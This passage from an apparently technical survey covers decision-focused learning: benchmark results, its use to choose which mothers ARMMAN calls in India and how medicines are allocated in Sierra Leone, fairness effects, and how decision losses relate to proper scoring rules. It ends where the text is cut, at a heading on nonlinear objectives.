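The 2024 version of the survey by Mandi and colleagues compares the two-stage pipeline and ten decision-focused methods on seven problems. They chose the settings of every method, including the two-stage pipeline, by its regret on validation data, then ran each one ten times from different random starting points. The table leaves out the seventh problem, choosing a subset of items, because its data contain past decisions but no costs, so the two-stage pipeline was not tested on it.

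| Problem | Forecasting model | How the two-stage pipeline did |
|---|---|---|
| Grid routes, degree 1 | Linear | Lowest regret, with SPO+ slightly behind and the rest well behind |
| Grid routes, degree 8 | Linear | Worse than all but one of the decision-focused methods |
| Portfolios with a limit on risk | Linear | Very good; SPO+ was slightly better except at degree 1, and four methods were worse |
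| Paths across maps from the game Warcraft | Convolutional neural network | Far worse than all eight methods tested |
| Scheduling jobs at Irish electricity prices | Linear | Worse than SPO+ and several others, better than two ranking losses |
| Knapsack with values based on the same prices | Linear | Worse than six methods at the smallest capacity; several did poorly at larger ones |
| Matching scientific articles that cite each other | Neural network | Close to most methods in two of three versions |

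The Warcraft result is the strongest in favour of decision training. The network predicts the cost of crossing each square from a picture of the terrain, and the optimizer then finds the lowest-cost path. The pipeline's disadvantage grew as the maps increased from 12 by 12 to 30 by 30 squares. Mandi and colleagues explain that a larger map involves more decisions, so the same forecast error is more likely to change at least one of them. The cost of each square depends on visible terrain, so a flexible network should in principle be able to learn it. But the theory for well-specified models applies when data is plentiful, and a large network may never have enough.

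No method was best on every problem. SPO+ was the most consistent, although it seldom had the lowest regret. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe's method, which adds a quadratic term to the objective and allows fractional decisions during training, had the lowest regret on the knapsack with the smallest capacity and was among the best at matching articles. It did poorly on job scheduling, and on portfolios it was worse than the two-stage pipeline. Mandi and colleagues attribute the difference between the knapsack and scheduling results to the fractional decisions, because allowing them barely changes the solution of a knapsack problem but probably changes a schedule a great deal. They could not run the method on the Warcraft maps because it needed too much computation.

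In the matching problem, every method's regret was above 80%, so the lack of a usable forecast mattered more than the choice of training loss. In the scheduling problem, several methods, including SPO+, took almost 100 times as long to train as the two-stage pipeline.

These experiments predate 2025, so they do not include LAVA or PEAR. Berden and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2026), who tested those two methods, also found that results depend heavily on the method and its settings.

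### When to expect a gain

Decision training helps most when the model is clearly wrong and there is a reason not to replace it. The available data may not support a more flexible model, or people may need to understand how the model works. Hu and colleagues give the example of shallow decision trees, which are easy to explain but can rarely represent the true relation, so it is worth choosing the tree that leads to the best decisions. Without such a reason, the first thing to try is a more flexible model with ordinary training.

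The planner also needs enough past decision problems, and there may be far fewer of these than individual observations. A year of half-hourly electricity prices contains 17,520 prices but only 365 daily scheduling problems. Mandi and colleagues describe a project on learning drivers' preferred delivery routes in which decision training showed no advantage. The project's researchers attributed this to having fewer than 200 training instances. *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that training on the decision loss makes overfitting more likely and that most research on the method ignores noise in the data. When data are limited, a mixture of the two losses can be safer, as Kao and colleagues found with their blend of regression coefficients.

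For decision training to win, forecast errors must also affect the decision. If one route is nearly always much faster than the others, most forecasts will lead to that route, leaving little regret to remove. Gains are more likely when many choices depend on the same forecasts, as on the larger Warcraft maps, or when some errors worsen the decision far more than others.

Decision training is also more likely to help when several unknowns move together. Mandi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Cameron, Hartford and colleagues showing that correlations between the forecast quantities increase the pipeline's disadvantage. Suppose the cost of serving a town is the price per parcel times the number of parcels, and that both are 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half. The average cost is 5, but multiplying the average forecasts gives 4. In a second town with the same parcel numbers but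 a constant price of 2, the average cost is 4. Both towns have the same average forecasts, so the planner can't use them to see which town costs more, even if they are perfectly accurate. Here the planner can also solve the problem by using ordinary training to forecast the cost directly.

Some of these conditions are hard to judge in advance, but comparing forecasters on held-out data takes little compute. Measuring an ordinary forecaster's regret takes one run of the optimizer per case, plus one to find the best decision in hindsight, which can be reused for every forecaster. A planner can train several forecasters for accuracy and keep the one with the lowest regret, much as Mandi and colleagues did when they chose the settings of their two-stage baseline. Decision training is then worth trying if the remaining regret is large enough to justify up to a hundred times the training time.

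## Allocating scarce public health interventions

The comparisons in the previous section used synthetic data or past records. Public health programmes have used decision-focused learning to make real decisions about which mothers get a phone call in India and how many packs of medicine go to each clinic in Sierra Leone.

The non-profit ARMMAN runs the Indian programme, which sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, review five years of work on the programme. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but there are only enough workers to call a small share each week.

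### Ranking mothers by the benefit of a call

Each week a mother is either engaged, meaning that she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, or disengaged. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on her current state and on whether a worker calls her, so four probabilities describe how her engagement changes. This is a *restless multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines. Each mother is an arm, and calling her is pulling it. The planner can call only $k$ of the thousands of mothers each week. The problem is called restless because a mother's state can change even when nobody calls her.

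Finding the best schedule for all the mothers together quickly becomes infeasible, since each additional mother doubles the number of possible combined states. The usual shortcut, which Whittle proposed in 1988, scores each mother separately. Suppose the programme received a subsidy $m$ for every week in which it did not call a mother. Her *Whittle index* is the smallest subsidy at which calling her and not calling her are equally good. The workers call the $k$ mothers with the highest indices.

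For a disengaged mother, let $p_0$ be the chance that she is engaged next week without a call and $q_0$ the chance with one. Let $p_1$ be the chance that she stays engaged without a call once she has started listening. A week of engagement is worth 1, and each week of delay multiplies that value by a discount factor $\gamma$. If $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the long-run values of the disengaged and engaged states, then at the index

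$$V_0 = m + \gamma\left[p_0 V_1 + (1-p_0)V_0\right],$$
$$V_0 = \gamma\left[q_0 V_1 + (1-q_0)V_0\right],$$
$$V_1 = 1 + m + \gamma\left[p_1 V_1 + (1-p_1)V_0\right].$$

The first two equations express that leaving her alone and calling her are equally good. The third assumes that an engaged mother is best left alone, which is true if a call helps her less than it would when she is disengaged. Solving for $m$ gives

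$$m = \frac{\gamma\,(q_0 - p_0)}{1 - \gamma\,(p_1 - p_0)} .$$

The numerator is the immediate effect of the call. The denominator is small when engagement tends to last, which makes the index larger.

Take three disengaged mothers, one available call, and $\gamma = 0.8$.

| Mother | Engaged next week without a call | Engaged next week with a call | Stays engaged once listening | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
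| Asha | 5% | 25% | 80% | 0.40 |
| Bina | 50% | 80% | 75% | 0.30 |
| Chitra | 2% | 7% | 27% | 0.05 |

Chitra is the most likely to stay disengaged, but a call would hardly change that. A call would raise Bina's chance of listening next week the most, but she may well come back by herself. Asha gets the call because she rarely returns without one and tends to keep listening once she is back.

In practice a model has to forecast these probabilities from facts such as age, education and stage of pregnancy. Suppose it forecasts a 15% chance that Asha listens after a call, when the true chance is 25%. Her index falls to 0.20, so the call goes to Bina, and the programme loses 0.10 of an engaged week. Now suppose the forecast for Asha is right, but the model gives Chitra a 25% chance after a call instead of 7%. That error is larger, but it raises Chitra's index only to 0.23, so Asha still gets the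 call and nothing is lost. With two calls to make, neither error would cause a loss.

### Training through the ranking

Two-stage training fits the probabilities to past records by maximum likelihood. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead train the network on the engagement that its calling policy would produce. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $P$ for the forecast probabilities, $W$ for the indices and $\pi$ for the chance of a call to each mother, the gradient is

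$$\frac{d\,\text{Engagement}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\,\text{Engagement}}{d\pi}\,\frac{d\pi}{dW}\,\frac{dW}{dP}\,\frac{dP}{d\theta} .$$

A program usually finds the index by trial and error, a process that can't be differentiated. But once it has found the index, it can identify which equations hold, like the three above, and differentiate them much as OptNet differentiates optimality conditions. The time for a training step grows in proportion to the number of mothers, whereas earlier methods, which differentiated through the optimal policy for all the mothers together, could not handle 30.

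The other obstacle is the choice of the top $k$, which changes in jumps. Wang and colleagues replace it with a soft version that gives every mother some chance of a call. A simple rule of this kind is

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W_i - t)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls the softness and the program sets the threshold $t$ so that the chances add up to $k$. For the forecast that underrates Asha, the indices are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. With $\tau = 0.025$, her chance of a call is 12%, Bina's is 88%, and Chitra's is below 0.1%. Raising an index by a small amount changes the expected benefit by 0.21 times that amount for Asha, $-0.21$ times for Bina and $-0.004$ times for Chitra. Training therefore adjusts the forecasts for the two mothers near the cut-off and almost ignores the third.

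Training raises Asha's index by raising her forecast chance of listening after a call, which was too low, and lowering her forecast chance of listening without one, even though that forecast was exactly right. It pushes slightly harder on the second forecast.

The example uses the true benefit of each call, which no real programme knows. In a routing problem, the planner can look up afterwards what every route would have cost. ARMMAN's records show only what each mother did after the decision that the workers actually made. Wang and colleagues therefore use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would have done from data collected under an old one. They count each recorded outcome in proportion to

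$$\rho = \prod_{\text{weeks}} \frac{\text{chance of the recorded action under the new policy}}{\text{chance of the recorded action under the old policy}} .$$

If the old policy gave a mother a 3% chance of a call and the new one gives her 90%, the estimate weights a recorded call by 30 and a recorded week without a call by about a tenth. The estimate then depends on the few mothers who happened to get calls, and training may favour a policy because those few did unusually well.

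On past ARMMAN data, with 18 calls a week among 639 mothers for seven weeks, decision-focused training led to an estimated gain of about 50 extra messages heard over making no calls. The estimated gain with two-stage training was about 15, no better than choosing mothers at random, even though the two-stage model had the better predictive loss. Decision-focused training also did better in a separate evaluation, which simulated the mothers from probabilities estimated on the data.

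### The field trial

In *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) report what they believe is the first real-world study of decision-focused learning. They randomly drew 9,000 mothers who had registered between April and June 2022 and listened to at least one message in the past 30 days, and split them into three balanced groups of 3,000. One group got no live calls. In each of the other two, workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks, following the two-stage model in one and the decision-focused model in the other. All groups kept receiving the automated messages, and the researchers tracked them for four more weeks.

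The main outcome is the drop in engagement from its starting level, summed over mothers and weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 mother-weeks of engagement.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, against no calls | 181 (10%) | 560 (31%) |
| p-value against no calls | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Share of the model's top $k$ who belonged there | 22% | 41% |
| Mean error of forecast probabilities, all mothers | 0.25 | 0.31 |
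| Mean error, mothers truly in the top $k$ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Negative log-likelihood, all mothers | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Negative log-likelihood, mothers truly in the top $k$ | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The 560 engaged weeks come to about 0.3 per call, compared with 0.1 for the two-stage model. The lead over the two-stage group is 379 weeks, not 560 as the 2026 review states.

The p-values are for comparisons of each method with no calls, so one significant result and one insignificant result do not establish that the two methods differ. If a direct comparison had about the same standard error as the two in the table, its p-value would be somewhat above 0.1. Verma and colleagues do report significant differences between the methods on a secondary measure. In the two weeks after a call, mothers in the decision-focused group listened to 17 more seconds of each message than before the call, and mothers in the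 two-stage group listened to about 7 more. This comparison covers only the mothers who got calls, and the models chose different mothers. A model that picked mothers who were about to resume listening anyway would also score well.

The two-stage method had done much better in an earlier trial, published by Mate and colleagues in 2022. Among 23,003 mothers over seven weeks, it prevented 32% of the engagement drops compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while calling mothers in a fixed rotation prevented 5%. The gap between the two-stage method's results in the two trials is thus as large as the gap between the two methods in the later trial. The evidence for decision training here is encouraging, but it comes from a single trial with six weeks of calls.

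Decision-focused training made the forecasts worse. A model that forecast 50% for everything would have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 per weekly transition. If the table's figures are averages per transition, as their size suggests, the decision-focused model did worse than that for mothers in general and only a little better for those in the true top $k$. These comparisons are rough because Verma and colleagues estimated the "true" probabilities from a few weeks of behaviour per mother. The indices computed from the decision-focused forecasts formed two clusters, one for mothers to call and one for the rest, whereas the two-stage indices had a single peak.

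The cut-off depends on the number of calls, so the training does too. In simulations with 100 mothers and 20 calls a week, models that Verma and colleagues had trained for a different number of calls lost up to 6% of their performance. The advantage of decision training shrank as the data on each mother grew. For a well-specified model, theory predicts the opposite, that scarce data favour two-stage training. Wang and colleagues also saw the advantage shrink with more data, and suggest that the larger forecast errors that come with scarce data leave more for decision training to correct.

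### From listening to health

ARMMAN's calling system has served more than 350,000 mothers since April 2022. It began with the two-stage model and later switched to the decision-focused one. Because listening to messages is only a means to better health, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did.

Researchers randomly assigned 34,453 mothers, in three cohorts by registration date, to a group in which a model chose who got calls or a group without these calls. The model also ranked the mothers in the second group, so the researchers could compare mothers who got a call with similar mothers who would have got one. Interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in then asked 23 questions. In the first two cohorts, 30.6% of the mothers in the call group were still taking calcium pills after giving birth,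 compared with 24.4% in the other group (p = 0.04). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.10). On a question about the baby's birth weight, the call group scored 0.84 and the other group 0.77 (p = 0.008).

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three as significant improvements. With 23 questions, though, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls did nothing, and none of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for this. On whether to feed the baby at night, the call group did slightly worse, with almost the same p-value as for iron. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its mothers already listening more. The survey also included only those in the call group who had picked up the worker's call, while the comparison group included mothers who might not have, and people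 who answer the phone may differ in other ways too.

The study had no group whose calls were chosen by a two-stage model and no group whose calls were chosen at random. Even if the health gains are real, they are evidence that calling mothers helps, and can't be attributed to how the model was trained.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Every three months, Sierra Leone distributes free medicines for pregnant women and young children to its public clinics. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unmet while some clinics had a surplus. Until 2023, they allocated the medicines with a spreadsheet that forecast demand from the past three months' average.

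Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, built a replacement with the government. For each product, let $b$ be the total supply, $s_n$ the stock already at clinic $n$, $D_n$ its uncertain demand and $a_n$ its allocation. The optimizer solves

$$\min_{a \ge 0} \sum_n \mathbb{E}\left[(D_n - s_n - a_n)^+\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_n a_n \le b .$$

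This is the unmet demand from the newsvendor problem, with a limit on total supply instead of a price. One more pack at a clinic reduces unmet demand only if demand would otherwise exceed stock. When supply is short, the best allocation therefore gives every clinic that receives packs the same probability of running out. A clinic that already has 100 packs gets none whether its forecast demand is 20 or 40, so mistaking one for the other is as harmless as the error about Chitra.

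*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (2022) presented the training method, which approximates the decision loss with a Taylor expansion. This turns decision-focused training into ordinary training with a weight on each past case. Clinics likely to run short get more weight. Chung and colleagues had found existing decision-focused methods too slow at this scale or incompatible with the rest of their system, but a random forest can use the weights directly.

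Chung and colleagues had at most 37 months of data for each product at each clinic, so they trained one forest on all medicines and another on all medical supplies. The records list how much patients received, which is less than they needed when a clinic ran out. They dropped those months, but this removed data from the very clinics that had shortages. To compensate, they added artificial cases that estimate demand from the number of women and children living near each clinic. Where real data are scarce, these cases bring the forecasts closer to the population-based estimates.

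The government first used the system in May 2023 in 5 of its 16 districts, which it chose by a randomized schedule. It fixed the other districts' supplies beforehand. Chung and colleagues compared 312 clinics in the five districts with a weighted combination of 746 others that had followed similar trends. Patients consumed an estimated 19% more of the allocated products than they would have without the system. The p-value is below 0.01 in the paper's text but below 0.05 in its table, and the coefficient and standard error agree with the table.

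Five districts is a small sample, and one good quarter in one of them could affect the result. But Chung and colleagues found a rise of 18% when they instead compared the products that the system allocated with 25 that it did not, across the country. The government extended the system, whose servers cost $30 a month, nationwide in the third quarter of 2023.

The 19% figure compares the whole new system with the old spreadsheet. The new system combined decision-aware training with better forecasts, cleaner data and direct allocation to clinics, and the deployment does not separate their effects. Evidence for the training itself comes from tests on historical data, in which it outperformed existing approaches.

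### Those who stay below the cut-off

A programme that ranks people by how much they would benefit will pass over some of those in greatest need. Chitra, for example, is worse off than Asha but never gets a call. The objective causes this, and it would happen even with accurate forecasts. Decision training adds another problem when the forecast for a mother far below the cut-off is wrong.

Suppose a call would benefit Chitra more than anyone, by 0.60 of an engaged week, while the model still gives her an index of 0.05. This error does a lot of harm, but training raises her index with a slope of only 0.003 because the soft rule gives her almost no chance of a call. The slope for Asha, whose error does less harm, is about sixty times larger. Two-stage training would keep correcting Chitra's forecast because it counts every mother's error. If no worker ever calls mothers like her, the next round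 of data will contain no evidence that calls help them.

The results on fairness are mixed but mostly reassuring. In the 2023 trial, the gains from the decision-focused model were largest among the mothers who listened least. In the earlier test on past data, however, only 2.8% of the mothers it chose had already given birth, compared with 13% for the two-stage model. The two methods did not differ significantly in the income of the mothers they chose, and 94% of those mothers were below the poverty line.

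In Sierra Leone, consumption rose by 32% at clinics that had previously run out of a product. Rural clinics gained without a loss to urban ones. Consumption rose by 36% at larger facilities but did not change significantly at smaller ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that staff shortages may limit what extra medicine can do at the smaller facilities. On a field visit, they found one small health post closed for two days in a row.

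Eligibility rules also exclude people before ranking starts. In the health study, the model ranked only mothers who had answered a message in the previous four weeks, which left out those whose phones were lost or disconnected. A programme can reserve some calls for a neglected group by adding a constraint to the optimizer. It can also make some calls at random, which would show whether the model is wrong about mothers it ranks low.

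### Forecasts that look like risk scores

ARMMAN had earlier used a different kind of model. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, analysed the call records of over 300,000 women to predict who would stop engaging. That forecast is a risk score, so a health worker can reasonably read a high number as a warning. The Whittle index instead measures the benefit of a call, so a low index can mean either that a mother is doing well or that a call would not help her.

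The probabilities behind the index are easier to misread because they have the same names as a risk model's outputs. A supervisor who saw a 2% chance that a mother would listen next week might send someone to visit her. In the decision-focused model, that figure could be far off because training had adjusted it to change how mothers were ranked. ARMMAN's system sends workers a list of mothers to call, which avoids the problem as long as nobody uses the probabilities for anything else.

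The weighted training in Sierra Leone carries less of this risk. If the weights depend only on facts known beforehand, the best forecast for a flexible model is still average demand, and the weights mainly determine where the forecast is most accurate. District pharmacists see the proposed allocations and can change them, but they seldom did. The overlap between the proposed and actual allocations was between 0.89 and 1.

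## What a decision loss rewards a forecaster for reporting

ARMMAN's health workers see only a list of mothers to call, and very different forecasts can produce the same list. In the earlier example, Asha has a 5% chance of listening next week without a call and a 25% chance with one, which gives her an index of 0.40. A model that put those chances at 40% and 74% would give her the same index. It would be badly wrong, but it would have the same decision loss as a model that got her chances right.

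A *scoring rule* sets a forecaster's penalty from the probabilities she reported and the outcome that followed. It is *proper* if reporting her true belief gives her the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives her a higher one. A well-known example is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the reported chance of an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 35% expects a penalty of $0.35(1-q)^2 + 0.65q^2$, which is lowest only at $q = 0.35$.

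### Why the truth is always among the best reports

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that almost any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule. Let $L(y, a)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $a_Q$ be the action with the lowest expected loss under the distribution $Q$. Someone acts on the reported distribution $Q$, and the forecaster's penalty is the resulting loss, $S(Q, y) = L(y, a_Q)$. If the outcomes really follow the distribution $P$, then

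$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[S(Q,Y)] &= \mathbb{E}_P[L(Y, a_Q)] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_P[L(Y, a_P)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_P[S(P,Y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The middle line holds because $a_P$ is by definition the best action under $P$, so no report can have a lower expected penalty than the true distribution.

The proof requires a rule that breaks ties between decisions before the outcome is known. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, select one best action for each distribution. The SPO loss instead scores a forecast by whichever tied decision turns out worst, so the proof does not cover forecasts that leave a tie. This is why a correct forecast of zero could score worse than a forecast of 1 in Elmachtoub and Grigas's degenerate example.

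Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves this by treating the report itself as the decision and the score as the loss, and credits Savage (1971) for the equivalence. Accuracy losses such as the Brier score are therefore decision losses too. Under the Brier score, however, the best report changes whenever the forecaster's belief changes, while the best route in a routing problem can stay the same.

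### One threshold

Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert can hire a marquee. Hiring it on a dry day wastes \$300, and going without it on a wet day loses \$700. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $300(1-p)$ with the marquee and $700p$ without it, so the organiser should hire it whenever $p$ exceeds 0.3.

If the true chance is 0.35, hiring has an expected loss of \$195 and not hiring one of \$245. Reports of 0.35 and 0.99 both lead the organiser to hire the marquee, so they have the same expected penalty. A report of 0.29 is much closer to the truth than 0.99, but it leads the organiser to go without the marquee and lose an extra \$50 on average. The loss is proper, since 0.35 is among the best reports, but not strictly proper, because every other report above 0.3 is equally good.

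Other decisions depend on other features of the forecast. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of guessing which of several outcomes will occur, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The best guess is the most likely outcome, so the loss depends on the reported distribution only through its most likely value. If the action is a number and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome, the best action is the mean. Least squares therefore gives a forecaster an incentive to report the mean honestly, but not the spread.

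### All thresholds

Now suppose many people use the forecast, each with a different threshold. Let $c$ be the loss from acting when the event does not happen, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to act when it does, so that acting is best when the chance exceeds $c$. The organiser's threshold is $c = 0.3$, with losses in thousands of dollars. For a report $q$, the loss is

$$S_c(q, y) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } q > c \text{ and } y = 0, \\ 1-c & \text{if } q \le c \text{ and } y = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

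Adding up these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^1 S_c(q,0)\,dc = \int_0^q c\,dc = \frac{q^2}{2}, \qquad \int_0^1 S_c(q,1)\,dc = \int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}.$$

Both results are half the Brier score, which is strictly proper. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports a different value $q$, anyone whose threshold $c$ lies between them makes the wrong decision and loses an extra $|p - c|$ on average. Integrating this loss over the thresholds between $p$ and $q$ gives $(p-q)^2/2$.

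The table shows the extra expected loss, in dollars, when the true chance of rain is 0.35. The middle column averages over nine organisers with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9.

| Reported chance | Threshold 0.3 only | Nine thresholds | All thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.29 | 50 | 5.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 205 |

A decision loss rewards a forecaster for reporting its exact belief only where some decision depends on it. With one organiser, forecasts of 0.35 and 0.99 lead to the same decision, so they receive the same loss. With nine organisers, those forecasts lead to different decisions, but forecasts of 0.35 and 0.39 still don't, because no organiser's threshold lies between them.

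Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved more generally that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of threshold losses. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and others in 1966. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, add that the score is strictly proper if almost every threshold has a positive weight. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the weights as a portfolio of future decisions, held by someone who does not yet know which one she will face. Levinstein uses the same result in the philosophy of belief, arguing that someone who judges a belief by the decisions she might base on it will end up measuring its accuracy with a proper scoring rule.

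The weights still matter. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the logarithmic score gives threshold $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 0.1% for an event whose true chance is 2% is off by 1.9 percentage points, as is a forecast of 51.9% for an event whose true chance is 50%. The two forecasts therefore have the same excess Brier score, but the first has about 57 times the excess logarithmic score.

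Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite, which happens when a forecaster assigns zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. The paper avoids choosing weights by plotting the average loss at each threshold. Forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had lower losses than the Korean ones at every threshold, so they were better for every user.

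A forecaster can do well at every threshold without being perfectly calibrated. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, consider a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another says 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right when she does. On the remaining days she says 49% when the true rate is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. She is slightly miscalibrated, but nobody would make worse decisions by following her instead of the first forecaster, and most people would make better ones.

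### What a choice of route reveals about costs

Savage's version of the theory shows that regret has the same structure as these scores. He wrote a proper score in terms of a convex function $\varphi$. The extra expected penalty for reporting $q$ when the chance is $p$ is

$$\varphi(p) - \varphi(q) - \varphi'(q)(p - q).$$

This is the height of the curve at $p$ above the tangent line drawn at $q$. For $\varphi(t) = t^2$, it is $(p-q)^2$, which is positive whenever $p \neq q$. For the concert organiser, $\varphi$ is flat up to 0.3 and then rises in a straight line. The tangent drawn at 0.99 follows the curve back to 0.3, so the height at 0.35 is zero.

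For cost forecasts, the corresponding curve is the lowest achievable cost $z^*$, turned upside down to make it convex. Since the optimizer's decision $w^*(\hat c)$ is the slope of $z^*$ at the forecast,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat c, c) = z^*(\hat c) + w^*(\hat c)^\top (c - \hat c) - z^*(c).$$

In a linear problem with a polyhedral feasible set, $z^*$ is linear on each of the cones described earlier, so regret depends only on which cone the cost forecast falls in. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that when costs are random, a forecast with a single best decision minimizes expected regret exactly when that decision is also best under the average costs. In the driver's problem, where A takes 10 minutes and B takes 9, a forecast of 3 minutes for A and 2 for B has the same regret as a forecast of the true times, because both lead the driver to choose B.

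The forecaster has even more freedom in a road network, because some errors cancel out on every route. If the forecast falls by five minutes for every road into a junction where no journey begins or ends, and rises by five minutes for every road out, the total for every route through the junction stays the same. On the 5-by-5 grid that Elmachtoub and Grigas used, the forecasts for the 40 roads can change in 24 independent ways without affecting the comparison between any two routes.

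A forecaster has less of this freedom when the decisions vary, as in the rain example. Suppose A is equally likely to take any time between 0 and 20 minutes, and the driver knows A's time each morning before choosing. B still takes 9. A forecast of 2 for B now sends the driver the slower way whenever A takes between 2 and 9 minutes, and the average regret is 1.2 minutes. A forecast of 10.5 does so only when A takes between 9 and 10.5 minutes, and the average regret is 0.06. When A always took 10 minutes, the forecast of 2 was better than the forecast of 10.5. The average regret is now the squared error divided by 40, so minimizing it gives an honest forecast for B. Similarly, a company that also delivered to the junction would notice the missing five minutes.

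The 20-point example from Elmachtoub and Grigas shows that a forecaster can get every choice right in a single decision problem without predicting the costs well. The lines for the two roads only have to cross in the right place, with road 2 cheaper before the crossing. A forecast of 0.85 for road 1 and $x$ for road 2 meets this condition without using the observed costs. Adding the same line to both forecasts, however steep, changes no decision. The badly fitting lines that Elmachtoub and Grigas draw minimize SPO+ as well as regret. Which of these solutions training finds depends partly on its starting point.

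### Flexible models

If the model can represent the average costs, reporting them honestly gives the lowest possible expected regret. Many other forecasts do too, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes honesty. With enough data, adding some squared error to the loss then doesn't make decisions worse, because the average costs minimize both parts. The squared error favors the average costs over other forecasts that lead to equally good decisions.

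SPO+ can also make the average the best forecast to report, if the costs vary enough. Let $g$ be the number of minutes by which the driver's forecast favours B. If B is faster on average and the costs vary symmetrically and continuously, expected SPO+ is lowest when A is faster as often as B is faster by more than $2g$ minutes. Suppose A always takes 10 minutes and B's time is normally distributed around 8 with a standard deviation of 2. A is faster on 16% of days, and B is faster by more than 4 minutes on another 16%. The minimum is therefore at $g = 2$, the true average difference.

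If B instead takes between 7 and 9 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely, A is never faster. SPO+ is then zero for every $g$ of 1.5 or more, so a forecast of 8 for B, the true average, has the same loss as a forecast of 1. The consistency theorem excludes this case by requiring a distribution with positive density everywhere.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, SPO+ may recover only part of the average. Elmachtoub and Grigas state that the minimum is unique whenever there is more than one feasible decision, but uniqueness also requires a feasible set that isn't flat in any direction, and the set of routes is flat. Adding five minutes to the forecasts for both A and B leaves SPO+ unchanged, as do the 24 kinds of change on the grid. The decisions are still best, but the forecast times may be wrong. Least squares recovers the average of every road's cost, and needs neither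 symmetry nor days on which the better route changes.

### Misspecified models

The proof that the truth is among the best reports assumes that the forecaster can report it. If the model is misspecified, it can't, and training on regret may then strictly favour a less accurate forecast.

Suppose A takes 10 minutes in any weather, and B takes 9 minutes, or 21 in heavy rain. The four kinds of weather in the table are equally common. The model's input is a number from 0 to 3 for the kind of weather, and its forecast of B's time must be a linear function of that number.

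| | Dry | Light rain | Moderate rain | Heavy rain | Mean squared error | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's true time | 9 | 9 | 9 | 21 | | |
| Least-squares line | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Most accurate line with zero regret | 5.3 | 7.7 | just under 10 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 0 |

The least-squares line sends the driver along A in light and moderate rain, wasting a minute each time. Any line with zero regret must be below 10 in moderate rain and above 10 in heavy rain, and even the most accurate of these has more than twice the squared error of the least-squares line. A zero-regret line that correctly forecast 21 for heavy rain would have to forecast a negative time for light rain.

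In the flexible case the distorted forecasts only tied with the undistorted one, but here they beat it. Training on regret therefore moves the model away from the least-squares line. Adding squared error to the loss now has a drawback, because it pulls the model back towards that line, which leads to worse decisions. The distortion can also mislead anyone who uses the forecast for something else. If A were closed in heavy rain, a dispatcher who relied on the zero-regret line would give the customer an arrival time almost nine minutes too early.

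If the model could forecast a separate number for each kind of weather, least squares would give 9, 9, 9 and 21, and the regret would be zero. The incentive to distort the forecasts comes from combining a decision loss with a model that is too simple.

### Nonlinear objectives

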